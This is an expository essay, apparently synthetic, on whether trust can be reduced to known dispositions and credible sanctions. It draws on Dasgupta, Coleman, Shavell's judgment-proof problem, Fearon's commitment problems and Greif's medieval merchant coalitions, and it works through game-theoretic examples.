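# Can trust be reduced to known dispositions and credible sanctions?

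## What trust is and what it would mean to reduce it

Trust is the attitude of someone who depends on another person to do something and accepts that the other person may not do it. It is involved in lending money, hiring a babysitter, following a doctor's advice and almost any purchase where payment and delivery happen at different times. Philosophers, economists, sociologists and psychologists study trust and disagree about what it is.

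In one family of theories, to trust someone is to predict that they will behave well, because you know what they are like and because they would lose something by cheating. The economist Partha Dasgupta and the political theorist Russell Hardin developed the two main versions, but the idea is much older. According to *Risk and Trust* (Nickel and Vaesen, 2012), Thomas Hobbes used the word "trust" for a rational confidence that others will cooperate in return, under a political authority strong enough to enforce their promises.

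A disposition is a person's stable tendency to act in a certain way, including in situations where nobody has yet observed that person. A credible sanction is a penalty that a person expects to suffer if caught cheating. To reduce trust to dispositions and sanctions is to claim that describing them leaves out nothing important about trust, which many philosophers deny.

### The parts of trust

Hardin described the basic form of trust as "A trusts B to do X", where A is the trustor, B is the trustee, and X is some particular thing. You may trust a colleague to keep a secret without trusting him to return a book, and hardly anyone trusts another person to do everything.

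In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod says that a trustor must accept some vulnerability and rely on the trustee to be both competent and willing. A parent who leaves her child with a babysitter accepts that the child may come to harm while she is out. She expects the sitter to know what to do if the child chokes, and to watch the child instead of falling asleep in front of the television. A sitter can meet one of these expectations and fail to meet the other.

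Philosophers mostly agree on this much. They disagree about why B is willing, and about whether his reason matters to A's trust or only the fact that he will act. The reduction is part of this disagreement, since dispositions and sanctions both explain why B would do X. So for convenience, we will assume from here on that B is able to do X and ask only about his motives.

Trust is A's attitude, while trustworthiness is the property of B that makes A's trust well placed. One often exists without the other. People trust a swindler who has excellent references, for example, and may not trust an honest stranger. McLeod adds that A's trust can be justified even when B is not trustworthy, because A may have had good evidence and still been wrong.

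Reliance is broader than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will happen, and you can rely on an alarm clock or a bus timetable. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, whose view McLeod reports, you can have doubts and still rely on something if you plan around the supposition that it will happen. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some further ingredient, and a popular way to identify that ingredient is that a person can betray you, not just disappoint you as an alarm clock can. Nickel and Vaesen also require that the trustor rely willingly, so someone who depends on another person only because he has forced her to, or because she has no alternative, does not trust him.

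Two of the writers discussed here use a fourth word, confidence, in different senses. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Luhmann (2000) distinguishes confidence from trust by whether you consider alternatives. Leaving the house every morning without a weapon, and without thinking about it, is confidence. Buying a used car or leaving a babysitter alone in the apartment is trust, because you could have refused and will regret your choice if it goes badly. The same relation can change from one to the other. For example, a visit to the doctor may feel like an unavoidable dependence on the medical system or a risk you decided to take.

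Dasgupta (2002), in *Social Capital and Economic Performance*, takes the word "confidence" from Luhmann and gives it an institutional meaning. Confidence concerns the ability of an institution or expert to do the job, while trust concerns underlying disposition, motivation and incentives. If the local police have too few officers to make the rounds, for example, residents lack confidence that they can prevent burglaries. If the officers are corrupt, residents do not trust them, however many there are. On Dasgupta's usage, we can have or lack either confidence or trust in the same police force, and Luhmann's distinction does not depend on whether we are dealing with a person or an institution.

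### A game with one round

Economists often study trust with a small game. In *The Trust Paradox*, James (2001) calls his version the Trust-Honor Game and has both players move at once. The game is easier to follow if they take turns. Two people, A and B, meet once. A first decides whether to trust B. If she does, B either honours her trust or cheats. A might be a householder deciding whether to pay in advance for a new roof, and B a builder passing through town who can do the work or disappear with the money.

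| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A does not trust | 0 | 0 |
| A trusts, B honours it | 10 | 10 |
| A trusts, B cheats | −30 | 25 |

Suppose A knows that B cares only about his own payoff. Suppose also that no court will hear the case, the two will never meet again, and nobody else will find out what B does. What should A do?

Dasgupta advises anyone considering an agreement to look at the world as the other party will see it when his turn comes. Game theorists therefore calculate backward, from the last move to the first. B moves last. By then A has paid, and B gets 10 if he does the work and 25 if he leaves, so he leaves. A can work this out before she pays. She will get −30 if she trusts B and 0 if she doesn't, so she keeps her money and the roof isn't repaired.

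Both players end up with nothing, when honoured trust would have given each of them 10. B's freedom to cheat is of no use to him, because A will not give him the chance to cheat, and he would be 10 better off if he could give up that freedom before A decided. He can promise to do the work, but after a promise alone he would still get 25 for cheating and only 10 for doing the work, and A knows that.

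In ordinary life A is rarely sure what sort of person B is. Let *p* be the probability, as she sees it, that he will honour her trust. If she trusts him, her expected payoff is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 30, which is positive only when *p* is greater than three quarters. This calculation closely fits a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, which James quotes. Gambetta says that to call someone trustworthy is to think it probable enough that he will act in a way that benefits us, or at least does not harm us, for us to consider cooperating with him. With these payoffs, and if A cares only about the average result, "enough" means more than three in four. That precision is a little misleading because, as Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg point out, the true probability is unknown and people can only estimate it roughly.

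A risks losing 30 to gain 10, which fits Luhmann's view that trust arises only where the possible damage may exceed the advantage. He regards anything less as ordinary calculation. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call this restriction arbitrary. They seem to be right, since we trust people with small things every day, although trust is harder to justify when the possible loss is large.

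A and B have "divergent interests" when B would gain, sanctions aside, by not doing what A trusts him to do. Here he would gain 15. Both players prefer honoured trust to no trust at all, so their interests diverge only after A has committed herself and before B has acted. If cheating brought B only 5, their interests would not diverge, and A would need to know only that B was competent and understood his own advantage.

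Some theorists define trust so that it requires divergent interests. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote a definition on which A's trusting act must give B a selfish reason to let her down. They object that partners with a common goal also trust each other, although neither has anything to gain by failing the other. The objection seems fair, but the cases with divergent interests are still the ones that test a theory of trust, because in the others B already has a selfish reason to do what A trusts B to do.

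A's position is worse because she cannot see some of what matters, and economists distinguish two forms of this problem. In hidden action, A cannot observe what B does, at least not in time to adjust her own choice. For example, the builder says he has replaced the rotten beams, but she cannot check because the new tiles cover them. In hidden information, B knows something about himself or the world that A does not, such as that his firm is about to go bankrupt or that he has done this to householders before. Dasgupta notes that the two call for similar analysis and treats them together.

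### Three claims

B would do the work if the sanction for cheating were large enough to cancel the extra 15, or if he had a disposition not to take the extra 15 even when he could. Defenders of the reduction hold that these are the only two things to look for. But "trust reduces to dispositions and sanctions" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

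- **The conceptual claim** is about what trust is. To trust B to do X just is to expect that he will do it, on the basis of his disposition and the sanctions he faces.
- **The explanatory claim** is about why people honour trust. They do it because of their dispositions and because of sanctions, and no other cause is needed.
- **The practical claim** is about what a trustor needs. If A knows B's disposition and the sanctions he faces, she knows all that she needs to know about his motives in order to decide.

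A café owner leaves a new cashier alone with the till every afternoon. She counts the money each evening, he knows she does, and he would lose his job if any were missing. She doesn't worry about leaving him there, and she seems to have everything she needs to make that decision, as the practical claim implies. But if you asked her whether she trusts him, she might well answer that she doesn't have to, because she counts the till. If her answer makes sense, the conceptual claim has a problem, because she has the expectation on the grounds the theory names and says that it isn't trust.

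Now suppose the cashier stole from his last two employers, and leaves this till alone because the owner knew about the thefts and hired him anyway. He would leave it alone even if she stopped counting the cash. The sanction does not explain why he does not steal, and general honesty does not seem to either, since he has never shown it. The owner's forecast was correct and her decision was sensible, but she relied on something other than his actual motive.

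The economist Oliver Williamson held a combination of this kind. Castelfranchi and Falcone report that he thought calculations of risk and safeguards fully explain commercial dealings, and concluded that "trust" was the wrong word for them. He called calculative trust "a contradiction in terms." For commerce, he accepted something close to the explanatory and practical claims but rejected the conceptual one.

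Each claim would need different evidence to refute it. One clear case of the expectation without trust, or of trust without the expectation, would refute the conceptual claim. The café owner may be a case of the expectation without trust. For trust without the expectation, McLeod describes parents who lend the family car to a teenager while believing that he may well abuse their trust, in the hope that trusting him will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. A defender of the claim can reply that these parents only act as though they trusted him. Counterexamples rarely settle the matter because the evidence consists largely of people's judgements about when the word "trust" applies, and those judgements vary.

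Castelfranchi and Falcone make a related objection to equating trust with a probability. A father who worries about the boy walking his daughter home asks his son about the boy's character, upbringing and morals, not for the probability of an assault. This is a strong objection to a theory that contains only a number, but a weaker one to a theory of dispositions and sanctions, which at least specifies what kind of facts the father should ask about.

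The explanatory claim can be tested against observed behaviour. It would fail if people honoured trust when no sanction threatened them and no stable tendency explained it, or if adding a sanction regularly made them less honest for reasons the theory could not explain. James mentions experiments in which people often cooperate when selfish players would not. These are evidence against pure self-interest, but they are not enough to refute the explanatory claim, because a cooperative disposition might explain them.

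The explanatory claim has content only if someone could identify the disposition beforehand, from evidence other than the act it is supposed to explain. A defender could say that the cashier has a disposition too, namely to repay people who take a chance on him, and perhaps he does. But if every motive counts as a disposition once we have seen someone act on it, no behaviour could refute the claim, and it would explain nothing. James has a similar worry about economic models that produce cooperation by changing the players' preferences, because the modeller can simply assume whatever preferences give the desired outcome.

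The practical claim would fail if people with good evidence about dispositions and sanctions kept getting hurt in ways that knowing more about the trustee's motives would have prevented. Even if the claim is true, it may not help much. The householder may be right that the builder's character and the penalties he faces are all she needs to know about his motives, but if she cannot find out how he treated earlier customers or check the work under the tiles, she still has no good way to decide whether to pay him.

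## Dasgupta's account of trust as disposition plus punishment

The householder has to judge what the builder will do once he has her money. In *Trust as a Commodity*, a chapter in a collection edited by Gambetta, Dasgupta (1988) gave an economist's account of what that judgment should rest on. In 2002 he restated the chapter's premises as ten short points, which he called "seemingly banal." Most of them are banal individually, but together they imply, less obviously, that A can rarely trust B without also trusting people she has never met.

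For Dasgupta, trust is an expectation about other people's actions when those actions affect what you should do and you have to choose before you can observe them. The actions may already have happened. For example, the householder may have to decide on a final payment for beams after the tiles have covered them.

### The premises

Dasgupta begins with punishment. Without a suitable punishment for breaking agreements, people would lack the incentive to keep them, and exchanges like the one over the roof would never start.

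The threat of punishment also has to be credible. A must have confidence that the enforcer is able to punish B and trust that it will do so. If the builder knows that the local court is six years behind with its cases, or that the judge is his cousin, the law against fraud gives him little reason to mend the roof. Neighbours can also act as enforcers by shunning or shaming a cheat, and so can the injured party, by refusing to deal with him again.

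Dasgupta comes closest to the reduction in his premise about promises. He holds that you don't trust a man to do something merely because he says he will. You trust him because what you know about his disposition, his abilities, his alternatives and their consequences leads you to expect that he will choose to keep his word. Dasgupta uses this premise to distinguish trusting someone from trusting them blindly, which he thinks unwise. But if people can trust blindly, then trust without such evidence is still trust. So the premise works better as an account of sensible trust than as a definition of trust in general, and it supports the practical claim more than the conceptual one.

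People learn about dispositions partly through reputation, which comes from observed conduct over time. Dasgupta treats a reputation as an asset that people invest in by giving up immediate gains for later ones. In the 1988 chapter he argued that honest and dishonest people both invest in reputation and may both behave honestly, though from different motives. A builder may do good work for ten years because he cares about the work or because he wants future customers, and his customers would see the same work in either case.

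Sanctions also depend on somebody noticing the breach. Watching people takes time and money, so the watchers need a reason to watch. In Dasgupta's example, workers in a firm monitor one another, a public agency has to check that the firm isn't discharging too much waste, and a free press may have to monitor the agency.

Because of these links, Dasgupta calls trust fragile. If you stop trusting the courts, you also stop trusting the strangers whom the courts kept honest. He suggests this is one reason doctors and lawyers have had strict codes of conduct and powerful guilds. People need medical and legal help even when trust is collapsing elsewhere, and a profession that polices its own members can keep providing it. The links also spread benefits, because if a third person trusts you and you come to trust me, that person may come to trust me too, despite having done nothing to help me earn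 a good name. Dasgupta concludes that people will probably invest too little in trust, since they don't receive all the benefits themselves.

### Four reasons to keep an agreement

Dasgupta gives four reasons why people keep agreements, and two of them do not require an enforcer. He therefore does not think that only fear keeps people honest, though the premises alone might give that impression.

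**Mutual affection.** People who care about each other, and know that they do, can expect each other to keep their word. Dasgupta's example is the household, whose members can also easily see what the others are doing. Economists model affection by letting one person's welfare count in another's. Suppose the builder values each unit of the householder's payoff at *a* units of his own. With the payoffs used earlier, honouring her trust is worth 10 + 10*a* to him and cheating is worth 25 − 30*a*. He mends her roof if *a* is greater than 0.375, which is less than half the weight he gives his own payoff. Affection covers few people, so a family that can run a farm would struggle to run a railway.

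Some people have a pro-social disposition, and others know that they are honourable. Dasgupta mentions two explanations for this disposition, natural selection among our hunter-gatherer ancestors and upbringing, and says that his argument works with either. On both, a person comes to hold a norm as her own and feels guilt or shame when she violates it. In *New Frontiers of Cooperation in the Economy* (2012), Dasgupta gives the example of an employee who works overtime simply to help an employer in unexpected need. This is kindness more than promise-keeping, since nobody had promised the extra hours. More relevant is his observation that fear of getting caught is not always what stops us from breaking the law.

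Such a disposition may extend only to some people. Dasgupta notes that parents may raise a child to be honest with their own clan and suspicious of everyone else, or even to cheat outsiders given the chance. A therefore needs to know whom B treats honourably, which she may not learn from a glowing reference by B's cousin.

James describes a model by the economist Robert Frank of how honest people can survive among cheats. In the model, honest and dishonest people choose partners for joint ventures, and each person's honesty shows imperfectly in some outward sign. Honest people who make the effort to learn to read the sign can find one another more often, and their numbers can grow. Even a selfish person might then do better with a disposition not to cheat, including when he is certain that nobody would catch him. He would gain little from this disposition if others could not recognise it.

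**Mutual enforcement.** People who deal with each other repeatedly can keep agreements without affection or honour. For example, five families who share an irrigation channel might each promise to clear their own stretch before the rains. If one family neglects its stretch, the others close its sluice. A family that secretly leaves that sluice open may lose its own water too, since the agreement can also penalise those who fail to punish. Dasgupta says that for this to work, the parties must understand the agreement, care enough about the future, see what the others do, and always have some chance of meeting again. They must also be unable to move away separately, a condition that a nomadic group can meet if it moves together.

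Under external enforcement, a third party enforces an explicit contract. Dasgupta's example is a supermarket purchase, where the law protects the grocer against counterfeit money and the customer against substandard goods. The third party is often the state, but in some rural communities it is a landowner, a priest or a council of elders.

Mutual and external enforcement require different kinds of evidence. Conduct is *observable* if the parties themselves can see it, and *publicly verifiable* if an outside enforcer can establish it. The five families can recognise careless work on the channel. A judge from the city, hearing one family blame laziness and another blame a flood, might be unable to tell which is right. The families can therefore enforce a promise that the judge cannot. Even where proof is possible, it may cost more than the promise was worth. Dasgupta gives these costs as one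 reason why societies with courts still rely on affection, honour and repeated dealings.

### How much work dispositions do

Dasgupta thinks punishment is needed because some people are less honourable than others, and because he expects some people to commit an offence if the gain from it is large compared with its gravity. James quotes a stronger remark from the 1988 chapter, that with the "right" incentives "even a trustworthy person can be relied upon to be untrustworthy." On this view, a disposition is like a threshold of gain below which a person will not cheat. The threshold may be very high, but A still has to compare it with what B could gain.

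Dasgupta counts shame both as a punishment that society can inflict and as part of an honourable disposition. If every unpleasant feeling about cheating were a punishment, honourable people would only be people who punish themselves severely, and the account would reduce to sanctions alone. It seems better to ask whether the feeling would arise if nobody found out. A builder who fears only that his neighbours will shun him has no reason to replace rotten beams while the tiles hide them, but a builder who would lie awake over the beams has a reason to replace them even if no one will ever look. That reason belongs to his disposition, and it is the one A needs him to have when she cannot inspect the work.

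### Who enforces the enforcer?

A court can keep the builder honest only if the judge does her job, and presumably someone has to give her a reason to do it. The press that watches Dasgupta's public agency could take bribes. If every enforcer needed another enforcer above it, A could never finish checking whether the sanction against B was credible.

Dasgupta answers that the chain eventually turns back on itself. A citizen obeys an authority because she expects most other citizens to obey it, including the ones who would arrest her. Since they all reason the same way, general acceptance is an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Dasgupta says it is held together "by its own bootstraps." A government can therefore stay in power even if most citizens think it unworthy, as long as each expects the rest to keep obeying.

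This explains why citizens obey the authority but not why the authority enforces their agreements fairly. Dasgupta says the authority does so because it fears reprisal, such as defeat in an election or an armed rebellion. For that threat to be credible, people must expect to need an enforcer indefinitely. A government and its citizens therefore deal with each other repeatedly, as the five families do, and external enforcement ultimately depends on mutual enforcement.

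The solution explains how a system of enforcement can last without a final enforcer, but it explains equally well how one can break down. When riots or a civil war lead people to doubt that others will obey, they fear sanctions less, more of them stop obeying, and the doubt proves correct. Dasgupta says that for all four reasons for keeping agreements, breaking an agreement is also an equilibrium wherever keeping it is one.

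Dasgupta calls a belief rational if events do not show it to be false, and more than one set of beliefs can pass this test. Suppose everyone in a country is willing to pay taxes if at least 60 per cent of the others pay. Everyone pays if they all expect the others to pay, and nobody pays if they all expect the others to evade. The citizens predict one another correctly in both cases, so both sets of beliefs are rational in his sense.

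Beliefs can produce the evidence that seems to justify them. Dasgupta describes a model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which employers wrongly believe that members of one group are less able, and so set a stricter standard for giving them demanding jobs. The workers then have less reason to train, so fewer do, and the employers find fewer qualified people in the group, as they expected. The model concerns skill, but a similar process could affect honesty. A lender who expects a group to default may offer its members only small loans on harsh terms, which would give them less to lose by defaulting.

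Dispositions can also depend on beliefs. In a model by Huang and Wu that James describes, an agent feels more remorse about betraying someone when he thinks betrayal is rare. An honest official who moves to a corrupt department might therefore become less honest even if the penalties stay the same. Dasgupta accepts that dispositions can themselves need explaining. He also notes that civic habits can change slowly for a long time and then collapse quickly once people's expectations no longer support them.

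This creates a difficulty for the reduction. Two villages could have the same laws and people with the same innate character, and yet promises might be worth something in one and nothing in the other. A visitor who knew only the laws and the characters could not tell which was which. A defender can fairly reply that knowing the sanctions B faces includes knowing whether people will impose them. But "sanctions" then includes what many people expect of many other people, and on Dasgupta's own definition much of that is trust. So A still needs trust in his account, though punishment allows her to trust the builder less if she can trust the court more.

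The theory also cannot explain why a village has the beliefs it has. Dasgupta says that it only identifies which beliefs could last, and that which of these a village ends up with may be a matter of historical accident. An outcome that lasts is not always good. Dasgupta points out that the members of a community can trust one another completely to do as they have said while one group exploits another.

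### How much expectation is enough?

Suppose that A has considered all this and thinks that B will honour her trust with probability *p*. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), gave a general rule for what she should do next. Let G be what she gains if B honours her trust and L what she loses if he cheats, compared with not trusting him at all. By the same averaging as in the one-round game, she should trust him when

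*p* > L / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 30, this gives the householder's threshold of 0.75 again. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so the threshold would be the same if she stood to gain 1,000 and lose 3,000. If she stood to gain 10 and lose 990, the threshold would be 0.99, and hardly any builder is that reliable.

Under this rule, A can sometimes make trust reasonable without learning anything new about B. If she pays in instalments, cutting her possible loss from 30 to 10, the threshold falls to 0.5. The builder also has less money to run away with, which may raise *p*. But if a safer arrangement would bring her a certain gain of 4, she should compare the builder with that instead of with zero, and with a possible loss of 30, *p* must exceed 0.85.

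Coleman's rule takes *p* as given, while Dasgupta's account says where it comes from. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *h* that B is honourable and would do the work without any threat. Otherwise he is an opportunist, who honours trust only when it pays. Let *s* be the probability that the sanctions would be enough to make it pay for an opportunist. Then

*p* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*.

If A is sure that B is an opportunist, *s* must exceed 0.75. If she thinks there is an even chance that he is honourable, *s* need only exceed 0.5. If she is more than three quarters sure that he is honourable, she can pay him even in a town with no courts and no gossip. Good character and punishment can therefore substitute for each other. The calculation is a simplification, because Dasgupta expects some honourable people to give way when the temptation is great, so *h* should fall as the amount of money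 in the builder's hands rises.

Gambetta defines trust as thinking good conduct probable enough to consider cooperating, which is closer to Coleman's rule than to Dasgupta's account. This definition gives a slightly awkward result when the stakes differ. Suppose A thinks B has a 0.6 probability of returning her ladder and the same probability of mending her roof. Losing the ladder would matter little to her, so she lends it to him, but she won't pay him in advance for the roof. By Gambetta's definition, she trusts him with the ladder but not with the roof, although she expects the same of him in both cases. Dasgupta's definition contains no threshold, so he can say that she trusts B equally in both cases but has more to lose over the roof.

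The two also differ in what they say about A's reasons. Suppose two householders each put the builder's reliability at 0.8. One has known him for twenty years. The other has never met him, but knows that his trade association holds a large deposit that he would forfeit for bad work. Both estimates are above 0.75, so both householders pay, and judged by probability alone they trust him equally. If the association goes bankrupt the next day, the second householder should cancel her order, but the first need not. Dasgupta would ask both why they chose 0.8 but would still say that both trust the builder, whereas Williamson would not call the second householder's attitude trust.

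## When a sanction is enough to keep someone honest

In the formula *p* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*, *s* is the probability that sanctions would make honouring trust the better choice for an opportunist. To estimate it, A has to compare what B would gain by cheating with what he would expect to lose. She can make this comparison exactly for two common sanctions, the loss of her future business and a fine. Suppose she assumes the worst, that B is an opportunist.

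### Losing a customer

Suppose the householder owns a street of old houses and needs one roof repaired every year. B earns 10 from a job if he does it well and 25 if he leaves rotten beams under the new tiles. If she finds the beams, she never hires him again.

Let *r* be B's payoff from honouring her trust, *t* his payoff from cheating, and *q* the probability that she detects it. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much B values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 to him now. The factor is lower if he is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

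If B does honest work every year, his earnings from her are worth

*r* + *dr* + *d*²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − *d*),

of which *dr* / (1 − *d*) lies in the future. By cheating he gains *t* − *r* now and loses that future income with probability *q*. He stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

*q* ≥ (*t* − *r*)(1 − *d*) / (*d* × *r*).

The same condition applies whether B is considering cheating once or every year until she catches him. With *r* = 10 and *t* = 25, it gives these results.

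| Discount factor | Value to B of her future business | Lowest detection chance that deters him |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | none is enough |
| 0.6 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 0.08 |

If B cares a lot about the future, A can miss most of his frauds and still keep him honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, she only needs to catch one in six. With a discount factor of 0.5, he would cheat even if she inspected every beam, because all her future business is worth 10 to him and cheating brings him an extra 15.

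### Paying a fine

Now suppose that they deal only once, but a court will fine B an amount *F* if it establishes that he cheated. Let *g* be his gain from cheating, which he keeps in any case. Cheating then brings him *g* for certain and costs him *F* with probability *q*, so the fine deters him if

*q* × *F* ≥ *g*.

With a gain of 15 and a detection chance of one in four, the fine must be at least 60. If the court also makes him hand back the 15, a fine of 45 is enough, since he still loses 60 in total when caught. Losing a customer works the same way, with *dr* / (1 − *d*) in place of *F*.

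A court cannot always make up for poor detection by raising the fine. If B owns only 40, he loses 40 whether the fine is 60 or 6,000. His expected loss is 10, which is less than he gains by cheating, so he cheats.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment proof." *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone who might cause an accident and has $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly as he would treat one of $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company worth $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it cannot lose more than it owns. The same limit applies to fines on an AI company that could do more harm than it could pay for.

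Such people also take too little care. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 5 to 3 per cent. It saves the potential victims $2,000 on average, so it is worth taking. But if the person with $30,000 is liable for every accident he causes, the precaution saves him only $600. If he is liable only when negligent, it spares him an expected loss of $1,500, so he takes it. Shavell shows that a negligence rule generally gives stronger incentives to take care for this reason. This works only if a court can verify whether he took the precaution.

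There are several remedies, none of them complete. The state can require people to buy liability insurance. Shavell points out that their premiums will then reflect the harm they are expected to cause, which discourages them from taking up risky activities that aren't worth the danger. But insurance leads them to take proper care only if the insurer can see how careful they are and charge accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured person has no financial reason to take care, and is more dangerous than if he had only his own $30,000 at stake. The state can also bar anyone with too few assets from a risky activity. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may exclude some people who should be allowed to take part. A small chemical firm, for example, might be able to pay for the harm it causes on average but not for its worst possible accident.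 Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive for the rest of society.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticise earlier writers for treating injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are not caught as the same problem. They are right to separate the two, because each calls for a different remedy. A larger fine may deter a rich builder who usually escapes detection, but it won't deter a poor one. To deter the poor builder, A could raise her chance of catching him from 0.25 to 0.375, or pay in instalments so that he never has more than 10 to gain by cheating.

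### Hidden cheating and known endings

So far we have assumed that A is equally likely to detect every kind of fraud. In practice, B chooses which fraud to commit. Suppose A would notice missing tiles nine times in ten, but rotten beams only once in twenty. Even if she detects most of the frauds that builders attempt, B will cheat on the beams. To judge whether her inspections deter him, she should look at the fraud that is easiest to hide.

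She may also punish him by mistake, for example by blaming him for a leak that a storm caused, and this weakens the sanction because he can suffer it even if he is honest. If an honest builder has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing her business in this way, and *d* is 0.9, her future business is worth about 62 to him instead of 90. Cheating then only raises his chance of losing it from 0.05 to *q*. To deter him, *q* must be at least 0.29 instead of 0.17.

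A sanction can fail completely when both sides know which round is the last. Suppose A announces that she will have exactly ten roofs repaired and then leave the country. B has no future business to lose when he does the tenth roof, so he will cheat on it, and A will not hire him for it. But then he has nothing to lose on the ninth roof either, since he won't get the tenth job whatever he does. The same reasoning applies to each earlier roof, back to the first, so A never hires him.

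Now suppose she has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after every roof. She will still need ten roofs on average, but B never knows that a job is the last one. If he is otherwise perfectly patient, his discount factor is 0.9 and a one-in-six chance of detection keeps him honest. This meets Dasgupta's condition for repeated dealings, that the parties always have some chance of meeting again. Dasgupta adds that representatives whom the parties care about can take their place, so a builder who will leave the firm to his daughter has a reason to do his last roof properly.

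The argument from the last round also requires A to be certain that B is an opportunist. If she thinks he may be honourable, she might still hire him for the tenth roof, and what he does on the ninth can affect whether she does.

### Prizes too large to punish

With a discount factor of 0.9, B loses at most 90 if A never hires him again. If she asks him to restore a mansion and he could gain 100 by cheating, he will cheat even if she is certain to find out. The same self-interest may have kept him honest for years while he repaired her ordinary roofs.

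A sanction may not deter a betrayal that would eliminate the person who could impose it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to agree on peace, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a successful betrayal leaves nobody to retaliate.

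Two states can be in a similar position when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose whichever state strikes first has a 0.7 chance of winning, and war costs each side a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. Each can then expect 0.6 of the prize by striking first, so each would need at least 0.6 to keep the peace, which adds up to more than the whole prize. In general, no peaceful division is stable if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize.

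Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have held extreme views about this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks it more likely that such an advantage leaves fewer settlements that both sides can accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

### A trustee who grows stronger

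A sanction that is large enough today may later be too small. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state (A) has to decide whether to trust a rising state (B). In each period, B proposes how to divide something valuable, and A either accepts or goes to war. The winner takes everything from then on.

Let the whole be worth 1 in each period, and let the discount factor *d* be 0.9, so that having all of it forever is worth 10. B has a 0.3 chance of winning a war today, but a 0.7 chance in any later period. War reduces each side's payoff by 2.

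If A fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, and B can expect 1. Both states would do better with an agreement that gives A a share of 0.6 forever, which would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B. But from the next period, a war will be worth only 1 to A, so B can then cut A's share to 0.1 and A will accept this. Even if B offered A everything in the first period to make up for the later cut, A would get only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. That is less than the 5 it can expect from fighting, so A attacks now.

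More generally, A attacks if

*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are B's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is what war costs A. A is not afraid that B will attack it one day. It is afraid of the peace terms it will have to accept when B is stronger.

In Fearon's model, two states know each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. A distrusts B because it knows what B will do, so better information does not always produce trust. The practical claim still holds, since A has all the information it needs to decide not to trust B. It would help A to learn that B keeps bargains even when nobody can force it to, but the model gives neither state a disposition of that kind.

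Fearon finds something similar in the origins of the First World War. Some German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would let Russia push harder in the Balkans against Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but no one could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause one. Similarly, in 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

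A rising power can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one state gained territory, the others expected to gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

Powell (2006) argues that one mechanism underlies preventive war, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory, but he also warns that "commitment problem" can become a label for anything. There is also evidence that Fearon's and Powell's models leave something out. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that these models predict that rising states will avoid war, because they gain by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan, which they count as weak but rising, went to war in the Second World War.

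### A punisher who would rather forgive

The householder has said that she will never hire B again if he cheats, but she may not carry out the threat. If he is the only builder in the area, refusing to hire him costs her 10 a year as well. He can apologise and point out that they are both losing by the quarrel. If he expects her to give in, the threat won't deter him from cheating.

Her threat is credible if she expects B to keep cheating, because she would rather get 0 than −30. But she might believe that he has learned his lesson, in which case she would expect to do better by taking him back. Whether the threat works depends largely on what each expects after a breach, when neither has much evidence.

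She can eventually forgive B and still deter him. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain detection, B loses 9 from one year without work, which is too little to deter him, but 17.1 from two years, which is enough. If she catches only half of his frauds, she needs to withhold work for four years. A fixed suspension may be more believable than a threat to shun him for life, because she gives up less by carrying it out. These calculations assume that the threat doesn't make B less willing to behave well, though experiments suggest it sometimes does.

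She can also make the threat more believable by finding another builder, since she would then lose very little by dropping B. But a town with many builders probably has many customers too, so B can replace her as easily as she can replace him. Losing her business would hurt him only if other customers heard that he had cheated her and dropped him too, and it isn't clear why they would turn away a useful builder for cheating somebody else.

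### Punishment by people who were not cheated

In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, the economic historian Avner Greif (1989) used the papers of eleventh-century merchants to study the Maghribis, Jewish traders from the western part of the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might send goods to Palermo for an agent to sell. The agent could easily report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. According to Greif, courts had limited ability to prevent this, so the traders relied on what he called a coalition.

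By his definition, merchants in the coalition employed only members as agents and agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated another member. If the cheat traded on his own account, members could also cheat him without losing their good name. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) quotes this definition and then disputes it.

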